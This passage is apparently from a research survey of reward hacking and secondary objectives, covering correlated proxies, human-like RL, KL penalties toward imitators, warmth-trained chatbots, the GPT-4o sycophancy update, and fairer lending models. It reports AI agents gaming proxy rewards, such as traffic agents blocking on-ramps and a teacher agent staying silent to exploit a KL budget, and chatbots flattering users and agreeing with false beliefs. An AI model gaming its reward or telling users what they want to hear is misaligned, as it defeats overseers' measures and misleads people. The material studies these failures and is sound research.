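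For any finite list of policies, however, there is a second reward that is not hackable and is neither constant nor equivalent to the first, unless the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this exception to correct a small error in the original result. The proof gradually changes the first reward until two policies tie, then stops before their order reverses. A designer could therefore avoid hackable pairs by restricting the robot to a short list of fixed policies, but would need to know each policy's true value to find a suitable reward.

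The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. It does not show that optimization will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference in harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts pairs that nobody needs to worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, but it is very unlikely to discover that policy by training to wash dishes.

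### Correlations that break under optimization

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding standard. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a reasonable *proxy* if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

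"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a simulation in which a few self-driving cars are meant to improve traffic flow. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when the cars optimized average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely and left the cars waiting to join it at a standstill.

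The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last column adds a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
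| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five, the correlation broke down under optimization and the true reward fell well below that of the base policy. The penalty reversed this, although each result uses the penalty weight that worked best. Choosing that weight requires some knowledge of the true reward, which a designer may not have when the harm is unmeasured.

The penalty uses *χ² divergence* (chi-squared), a measure of how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. With r for the correlation, and with gains in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

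true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ², which measures how far the policy has moved, is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Whether the same proxy gain is safe therefore depends on how far the policy has moved, even when the correlation is the same.

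χ² is more sensitive than KL divergence to actions that were once rare. By KL divergence, taking an action once in a hundred times instead of once in a thousand was a smaller change than turning left 60% of the time instead of 50%. With χ² it is the larger one, at 0.081 against 0.040. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* welcomes the bound but calls it "pretty restrictive" in practice, because the new policy can't make any state vastly more likely than it was before.

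Limiting how much primary reward a policy may lose doesn't keep its χ² divergence from the base policy small. If a robot switches to an equally fast route through streets it has never used, it loses no reward, but the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't constrain rewards in situations that policy never visits. A designer who has seen human-likeness coincide with careful driving on the old streets therefore has no evidence that it will do so on the new ones.

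### Does slack itself make systems safer?

Some people see slack as a safety measure. The essay *Aligned AI Needs Slack* argues that a system that maximizes a precisely defined goal will sacrifice everything else to it. If a system would accept any of many outcomes, those outcomes might include some that people would like, and the system would have no reason to deceive its creators to reach a particular one.

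A commenter replied with the extreme case of an AI that gives every possible world a score of 3. This AI has unlimited slack and no incentive either to trick anyone or to avoid doing so. Its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties, and until someone specifies that, nobody can tell whether the outcome will be good.

Slack alone isn't enough for safety, but it makes safer policies available when the policy with the best primary score is harmful. The box-pushing robot could avoid the rug only because its designers allowed it some extra time. Slack can also reduce the pressure to exploit errors in the primary objective, as long as the system doesn't put the same effort into exploiting errors in the second goal. Whether slack reduces harm in practice depends on how the system chooses among the extra policies.

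In the example of the corner-cutting robot, a second goal of protecting the grass would reduce damage by 1.0 with the same slack of 0.01, while human-likeness increases it by 0.995. A designer who suspects a problem might subtract some multiple of the harm from human-likeness and use the result as the second goal. With a weight of 0.05 on the harm, the damage is still 0.98. A weight of 0.1 removes the damage, but also nine tenths of the gain in human-likeness. With a weight of 0.2, the robot reduces damage by 0.995 but becomes less human-like than it was before the designer allowed any slack.

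## What happens when the second goal is to be human-like?

In the delivery robot examples, human-likeness was an invented score. Researchers who build human-like systems use the word to mean moving like a person, choosing actions a person would probably choose, or talking like a warm person. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a chatbot can sound kind while giving medical advice that no doctor would give.

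### Moving like a person

Agents trained only for reward often move strangely. In 3D games they shake from side to side and spin on the spot, because this is a quick way to look for targets. People rarely do this because it is tiring.

Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, looked for human-like behaviour within the set of near-optimal policies. They minimized shaking and spinning while requiring the return to stay above a threshold, which they suggested setting at 80% of the best return an agent reaches without any penalty. It is more common to maximize the return while limiting shaking and spinning, but a designer seldom knows how much of either a task requires. In a banana-collecting game, for instance, an agent has to shake a little to do well.

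They defined the two costs as follows:

- *Shaking* is the number of times the agent reverses direction within eight consecutive horizontal actions, divided by seven. The sequence left, pause, right, right, left, pause, pause, right contains three reversals and costs 3/7.
- *Spinning* costs 1 each time the agent turns all the way round and faces the same way again.

The agent's reward falls by the total cost times a weight. The weight is close to zero while the agent's recent scores are far below the threshold, and it grows as they approach and pass it. The agent therefore learns the task first and becomes more human-like later. The threshold only changes the weight, so the final policy isn't guaranteed to score above it.

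In the banana game, the agent scored slightly less than one trained without the penalty, but it shook much less and hardly spun. It also outscored eight people who played a total of 80 games. An agent with a fixed penalty weight did much worse. It almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the agent with no penalty, even though the penalty covered both shaking and spinning.

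The method also did worse in a maze where the agent has to look around to find a hidden platform. Whenever the agent scored well, the penalty grew and discouraged it from looking around, so it had trouble finding the platform and its score fell again.

Ho and colleagues judged human-likeness by the same two measures they had trained the agent to reduce. An agent that kept both low but moved oddly in some other way would have counted as human-like.

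Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, avoided hand-written costs by learning from recordings of people. They used four tasks for a simulated robot hand: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. Their method works like this:

1. Cut the recordings into short sequences of actions, nine actions long in the best version.
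2. Train a network to summarize these sequences as a small set of typical human moves, which it adapts to the current situation.
3. Train the agent to pick one of these moves, carry out all its actions, and then pick the next.

This reverses the order of the objectives. The agent maximizes its reward using only human-like moves, so no slack parameter limits how much task score it may lose.

The table shows averages over the four tasks for three learning algorithms, each with and without the human moves. A similarity of 1 means the agent's movements are as close to the human recordings as those recordings are to each other, and 0 means they are no closer than random movements. The last column shows how often evaluators who saw one video of a person and one of the agent mistook the agent for the person.

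| Algorithm | Similarity to people | Task success | Evaluators fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with human moves | 0.63 | 39% | 32% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% | 19% |
| SAC with human moves | 0.56 | 28% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 68% | 24% |
| RLPD with human moves | 0.56 | 52% | 39% |

The human moves helped the two weaker algorithms succeed more often, perhaps because they left fewer useless actions to try. With RLPD, the strongest algorithm, average success fell by 16 percentage points. Most of that loss came from the hammer, where success fell from 100% to 56%, and the pen, where it fell from 62% to 42%. Guo and colleagues write that similarity improved "without significantly sacrificing task success rate", which isn't true of RLPD on those two tasks. A designer willing to lose at most a tenth of the original success rate would have rejected both agents. The results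 also varied a lot between runs, especially for the hammer.

An agent's movements can look human even when it fails at its task. When the IQL and SAC agents used human moves on the hammer task, their similarity scores were above 0.6, but their success rate was 0%.

Nineteen evaluators judged the videos. They were wrong about the best agent 39% of the time, and they would have been wrong half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person, so it was still recognizable. In a separate test, where both videos could show agents, the best agent won 71% of its comparisons and the human recordings won 74%. Those figures include comparisons with the clumsiest agents, so they don't show that the two were almost equal.

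Neither study measured harm outside the task. One evaluator complained that an agent trained without human moves "opened the door rudely" because it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. Guo and colleagues suggest that human-like movement could make robots safer to work beside. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Choosing what a person would probably choose

A system can stay close to what people would decide instead of imitating how they move. In one proposal, developers stop an AI partway through a task and ask a person to continue from there as effectively and safely as they can. The developers then train a second model, an *imitator*, to predict such continuations, and penalize the AI for its KL divergence from the imitator.

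The argument for this penalty is that it heavily penalizes actions people would hardly ever take. If an AI used its free choices to serve a hidden aim, many of those choices would probably look odd for a person. Suppose a person would take some action once in a million times. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 *nats* (the unit when the logarithm is natural). An imitator of careful people may also be a better reference than the model that training started with, which could have hidden aims or be much less capable than people.

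One objection is that the penalty ties the system to human ability. An excellent experiment that one scientist in a million would think of also incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. The method also needs new human work, because people have to continue from the situations the AI reaches. That may be impractical for AI that does research at least as well as people. Staying close to human behavior also doesn't prevent harms that people commonly cause, such as splashing pedestrians while driving.

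### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

Another problem, described in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), is that the penalty keeps the policy close to the imitator, when the policy needs to stay close to the people the imitator copies.

Suppose couriers never reverse into driveways, and an imitator trained on their data gives this action a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out. The divergence of the couriers from the imitator is only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but an infinite divergence from the couriers, since it sometimes does something they never do. So a small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the couriers, even when the couriers' divergence from the imitator is also small.

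Their main theorem concerns a much larger departure from human behaviour. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human actions seen so far. The imitator initially halves a program's weight for each extra *bit* (a single 0 or 1) of length, then updates the weights according to how well each program predicted the data. This method, called *Solomonoff induction*, is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

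The theorem also needs an event E that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in a delivery robot's life. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the human actions well.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target, which can be close to the best possible.
3. The variant needs extra instructions to recognize E, calculate the reward and run the search. If they take Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
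4. Because E has never happened, the variant and the original have made the same predictions so far. The human data therefore can't lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.
5. When E happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to reward-seeking behaviour from then on.
6. A policy that follows this behaviour with certainty has a divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it runs.

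With Δ = 30, the imitator assigns the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a billion, and the divergence is at most about 21 nats. Real instructions would probably be longer than 30 bits. Still, if a chatbot is allowed an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), its total allowance reaches 21 nats after 210 tokens.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data matters only because simple events stop being new, so E has to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

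The theorem doesn't show that near-optimal behaviour is harmful. Such harm depends on the reward being flawed in a way that makes the highest-scoring policies bad, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples. In that case, choosing the near-optimal policy closest to an imitator may not help, because a policy that exploits the flaw can be quite close to the imitator.

### A teacher who says nothing

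Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral played a student and the agent played a teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The imitator was also Mixtral, which had learned to predict human text.

The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation instead of a penalty. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so each further silence used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it managed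 to stay silent only some of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from the imitator's. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

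Lengthening the conversations without increasing the budget did not make the agent more normal. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. The average divergence per token fell, though, so a developer who watched only that average would have thought the longer conversations were closer to human ones.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, and Mixtral only roughly approximates an ideal imitator. The harm was also mild.

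KL divergence still has an advantage over some other measures of distance, because a finite limit on it rules out anything the reference policy never does. A limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of outcomes, does not guarantee this. With a limit of 0.01, a policy could do something forbidden almost 1% of the time, even if the reference perfectly copied a careful person.

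Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives reversing into a driveway a probability of 10% and another gives it 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, a policy within some KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and a system that relied on one would sometimes have to stop and wait for help.

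### Talking like a warm person

Many companies train chatbots to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested whether this makes chatbots less accurate.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself on the warmer replies.

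They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

| Questions | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
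| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average over the four tasks | 7.43 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also states a false belief | 11 |
| User expresses an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

For example, a user might write that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model would correct the mistake, while the warm one might sympathize and agree. Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is called *sycophancy*.

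The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. The averages exceed 10 points only when the user expresses sadness or a false belief, and even then they are near the bottom of that range. The upper part of the range must therefore describe particular combinations of model, task and wording, and 7.43 is the better figure for an ordinary question.

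The warm models scored about the same as the originals on general benchmarks of broad knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning itself, rather than warmth, caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they were lower than the warm models' in every condition. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on error rates only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent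 effects.

### Which score was the primary objective?

Whether the warm models belonged to the near-optimal set depends on which tests define it. With MMLU and GSM8K and a small slack, most of the warm models would have passed, and the harm from their extra factual errors would have gone unmeasured. With the four factual tests and a slack of 5 points, the average warm model would have failed.

Even factual tests can miss some of the harm. With a slack of 8 points on plain questions, the average warm model passes, because its error rate rises by only 7.43 points. But the increase is 11.9 points when users say they are sad, and sad people may also rely most on a warm chatbot.

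The researchers, however, trained the models to imitate warm replies and measured accuracy afterwards, without setting a limit on how much accuracy the models could lose. A developer who searched for the warmest model that also passed the factual tests, including versions in which the user is sad, might find one that is both warm and accurate.

Warmth and agreement may go together in models because they often do in human writing. People soften bad news and tell white lies to keep relationships pleasant, and a model trained on their words may learn warmth and agreement together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, warmth resembles the corner-cutting robot's human-likeness, because the easiest way to increase that also did damage.

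### Is warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Oxford study lacked an important control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on either the original replies or warm ones.

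Three of their tests, on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions, also appear in the Oxford study. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. On average, then, training on these conversations was enough to cause the whole loss without any added warmth. The results varied by model. On trivia, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more than the neutral versions, but the warm DeepSeek lost 9 points less.

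This conflicts with the cold-style control, in which training on the same kind of conversations did little damage. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and training settings. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o also rewrote replies to make them cold, whereas Shi and colleagues' neutral replies were ChatGPT's own. Training the same models on neutral, warm and cold replies with the same settings could resolve the conflict, but neither study includes all three kinds of reply.

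Shi and colleagues also made a dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the skills they were testing. One version was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With the warm version, Llama lost only 1 point in mathematics and none on common misconceptions.

Uniform warmth still seemed to make models more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. On MASK, which tests for this, the uniformly warm Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the originals. When tone depended on the task, Llama and DeepSeek scored 8 and 6 points lower than the originals, and Qwen scored 20 points higher. The test has only 125 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, but all three models did better with varied tone than with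 uniform warmth.

Instructions had less predictable effects than training. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every situation, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. With the same instructions, Llama's mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because their detail helped it reason. But its medical reasoning score halved. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when it was told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

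### Newer chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the warmth training on the leading models of late 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used chatbots without further training. A language model played a user who kept pressing a point over five messages, and another model gave the chatbot separate scores for sycophancy and for acknowledging the user's feelings. For example, if a user believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so, a good reply corrects the belief and acknowledges the humiliation.

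The chatbots often gave in to the user. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, the chatbots gave in less but became cold and dismissive. The trade-off therefore also appears when developers push for accuracy instead.

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario. When only one version made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. The scenarios are therefore harder than a random sample of conversations, so these results don't show how often chatbots give in during ordinary use.

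### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy has also reached the public through a routine product update. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

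OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in training a model update. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

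Like any weighted sum, this mix set no limit on how much primary reward could be lost. Requiring the primary reward to stay within a slack of its previous level might have limited the damage, if that reward actually reflected sycophancy.

Before deciding whether to release the update, OpenAI ran it on its own test sets, where the scores generally looked good, and gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. User approval was part of what the new signal rewarded, so it was poor evidence that the signal had done no harm.

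OpenAI's account is its own early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, so the ratings may have caused most of the problem or only part of it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when user tests look good.

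## Can a fairer model be found without losing accuracy?

Unequal outcomes between groups are easier to measure than sycophancy because lenders and employers can calculate them from their own decisions. These firms can therefore make equal outcomes the secondary objective and look for an equally accurate model that produces smaller differences in outcomes between groups.

A common measure of fairness is the *gap in selection rates*, the share of one group that a model approves minus the share of another. The table compares two lending models on the same 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 60 would repay.

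| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70 | 60 |
| Women approved | 50 | 60 |
| Good borrowers refused | 10 women | 5 men, 5 women |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10 men | 5 men, 5 women |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Gap in selection rates | 20 points | 0 points |

Both models make 20 mistakes, but all of model A's mistakes favour men. The gap doesn't depend on who repays, so a lender can compute it as soon as it has made its decisions. For the same reason, a gap of zero doesn't show that the loans went to people who will repay them.

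### The case for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a model like B almost always exists. If a model makes avoidable mistakes, other models make roughly as many mistakes but on different people, and some of these models have a smaller gap. Unless a firm has happened to find the model with the smallest gap, there is a *less discriminatory algorithm*, one that serves the same purpose equally well with a smaller gap. A firm that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it.

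This matters in US law because of *disparate impact*, which is when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Black and colleagues describe a three-step test that is broadly similar for employment (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), housing (the Fair Housing Act) and credit (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act):

1. The person suing shows that the practice has a disparate impact.
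2. The firm shows a legitimate business reason for the practice.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less impact.

The third step is hard for a rejected applicant, who usually has neither the firm's data nor its training system. The firm's developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one, so recording the gap for each takes little extra work. Black and colleagues therefore argue that firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search before they use a model. Federal guidelines from 1978 provide some precedent, since employers were expected to look for alternatives when they justified a hiring test.

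Black and colleagues don't promise large gains, because a very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which change to training will narrow the gap most, and searching costs money. Their practical example is Upstart, which uses machine learning to decide on loans. An independent monitor found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance, even though it explored only part of the development process.

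### How much the gap varies

Dai and colleagues measured how much a deliberate search for a fairer model can achieve. They count any list of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a dataset as a model, which makes the near-optimal set as large as possible. They estimate each person's probability p of a good outcome. The most accurate rule approves everyone with p above 0.5, and reversing one decision adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes, which is 0.1 for someone with p = 0.55 and 0.8 for someone with p = 0.9.

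Reversing the closest decisions therefore narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and its approval rate is 10 points higher for men. It can close the gap by rejecting the 25 approved men nearest the approval threshold and approving the 25 rejected women nearest it. If each reversal adds 0.1 expected mistakes on average, the lender can expect 5 more mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

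The results on real datasets were similar. Dai and colleagues removed the whole gap while losing less than half a point of accuracy on German Credit (1,000 people) and on Heritage Health (184,308). On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income (46,443), they lost slightly more than two points.

Random search did less well. On German Credit with a slack of two points, the fairest of 40 randomly drawn near-optimal models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On Heritage Health, random draws from the full set achieved little, but draws from linear models alone did better.

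More slack gives a firm more models to choose from. On German Credit, raising the slack from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. But on large datasets, nearly all the models in the full set lose almost as much accuracy as the slack allows, so a firm that picks one at random should expect to lose that much. The linear models lost far less, on average 2% of the permitted amount on Heritage Health.

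The deliberate method amounts to setting a separate approval threshold for each group, so the lender has to use an applicant's sex or age in the decision itself. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether, and how far, the law permits this.

### The range within simple models

A firm may want a model that people can read. Langlade and colleagues used records of credit card customers in Taiwan to calculate the smallest and largest gaps possible for two classes of readable model, scoring systems and decision diagrams. A *scoring system* adds up whole-number points for each fact about a customer, and a *decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. In the table, a negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

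| Model class | 1% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, up to 15 non-zero weights | −16.0 to 5.9 points | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scoring system, up to 9 non-zero weights | No such model | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 internal nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |

Each tolerance is a share of the difference in accuracy between the best model and one that always predicts the most common outcome, not a number of percentage points. If the best model misclassifies 80 of 500 customers and the constant prediction misclassifies 110, a tolerance of 20% allows six extra mistakes and a tolerance of 1% allows none. Even models that tie for the best training accuracy can therefore have gaps that differ by more than 20 points.

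A firm could use such a calculation to defend itself. Langlade and colleagues write that with at most nine weights and a tolerance of 10%, discrimination against women on this dataset is "certifiably inevitable", because even the most favourable gap is −0.9 points. However, that figure averages five samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. With an average so close to zero and a spread that large, at least one sample must have allowed a model that did not disadvantage women. Decision diagrams also allowed gaps in either direction at every tolerance, so the claim could hold only for scoring systems.

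All these gaps come from training samples of 500 people. The solver searched for the most extreme gap on those same people, so the range for new customers is probably narrower.

### What a firm can know before deployment

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that measured scores alone can't establish that one model is a fair replacement for another. For example, a rule could approve everyone in a lender's old records who repaid, reject those who didn't, and approve everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it.

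Developers normally expose such a rule by testing it on data they didn't use to build it. In a lawsuit, there may be no such data left, because both sides have seen all of it. New data are incomplete, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that we can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. For two models of the same class, a comparison on representative data is usually enough to show this. But if a firm used a simple regression and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network, the network may look better only because it overfits the data, so the court has to judge whether its advantage would hold on new data.

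Suppose two models look identical before deployment and the firm picks one arbitrarily. A year of real applicants then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should use only pre-deployment data to decide whether the firm did wrong, because the firm had no way to tell the models apart. The later data are helpful for deciding which model the firm should use from now on. They leave courts to resolve the tension between these aims.

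### Is the search too hard?

A firm might argue that closing the gap must reduce accuracy. This is true of a perfect model if the groups differ in the share of people who would repay. Suppose 400 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly these people, so its gap is 20 percentage points. Closing the gap requires at least 100 wrong decisions, such as refusing 100 men who would repay, which lowers accuracy to 90%.

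Laufer and colleagues turn this into a general threshold. They define a model's *utility* as the share of good applicants it approves minus λ times the share of bad applicants it approves, where λ is how much the firm minds bad loans. With group 1 as the group that repays more often, some rule with no gap is at least as good as the firm's model whenever the model's utility is at most

U* = 1 − min( n₁/n₊ , λn₂/n₋ ) · (BR₁ − BR₂)

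Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR is the share of good applicants in a group. With λ = 1, the example gives 1 − (500/700) × 0.2, or about 0.86. A model that approves 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones has a utility of 0.5, so the trade-off doesn't justify its gap. But the alternative rule may depend on knowing who will repay, so the theorem doesn't show that a firm could train a model to match it.

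The second objection is that finding a fairer model can be computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory algorithm exists is *NP-complete*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact total. Dai and colleagues can find the exact optimum quickly because they reverse decisions one person at a time, and each reversal within a group changes the gap by the same amount. In the NP-complete version, everyone with the same recorded facts gets the same decision, so the changes to the gap come in many sizes.

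Only the exact optimum is hard to find. A firm that knows the population can efficiently find a model whose gap is as close to the smallest possible as it likes. Laufer and colleagues therefore recommend counting an alternative only if it improves on the firm's model by some minimum amount. No alternative can then count against a firm whose model is within that amount of the optimum. If an alternative does improve on the firm's model by more than that, it suggests that the firm didn't search properly.

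### The luckiest of a hundred models

The simplest search is to train many models and keep the one with the smallest measured fairness gap. As with accuracy, picking the best of many scores makes the chosen model look better than it is.

Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points. The firm measures each on 1,250 men and 1,250 women, and each model approves about half of them. The standard error of a measured gap is

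√(0.5 × 0.5/1,250 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,250) = 0.02

or 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the luckiest of 100 models looks about 2.5 standard errors fairer than it is. The winner therefore appears to have a gap of 5 points, although its true gap is still 10.

If the firm tests every model on the same people and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the false gain is 2.5 points instead of 5.

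Usually some of the gain is real. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured gaps have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The model with the smallest measured gap looks 5.6 points fairer than the average model, but only a fifth of that difference, or 1.1 points, is real.

The firm can find out how much of the gain is real by measuring the chosen model again on people whose data wasn't used to choose it. The luck that got the model chosen doesn't carry over to them, so the new measurement is correct on average. But if the firm measures ten finalists on the fresh data and keeps the best, luck can again account for about 3 points. A fresh set of the same size also has a standard error of 2 points, which is too large to confirm a gain of 1.1 points. Cutting the standard error to half a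 point would take 40,000 people.

Laufer and colleagues ran this kind of check by repeatedly taking 100 models, choosing the one with the smallest gap on one part of the data, and measuring it on fresh data. The table compares the chosen model's results on the Adult dataset with the average of the 100 models. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the fresh data.

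| Model and source of variety | Change in gap | Change in utility | Still the fairest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. Utility rose with the random forests, so there was no trade-off, but it fell significantly with logistic regression.

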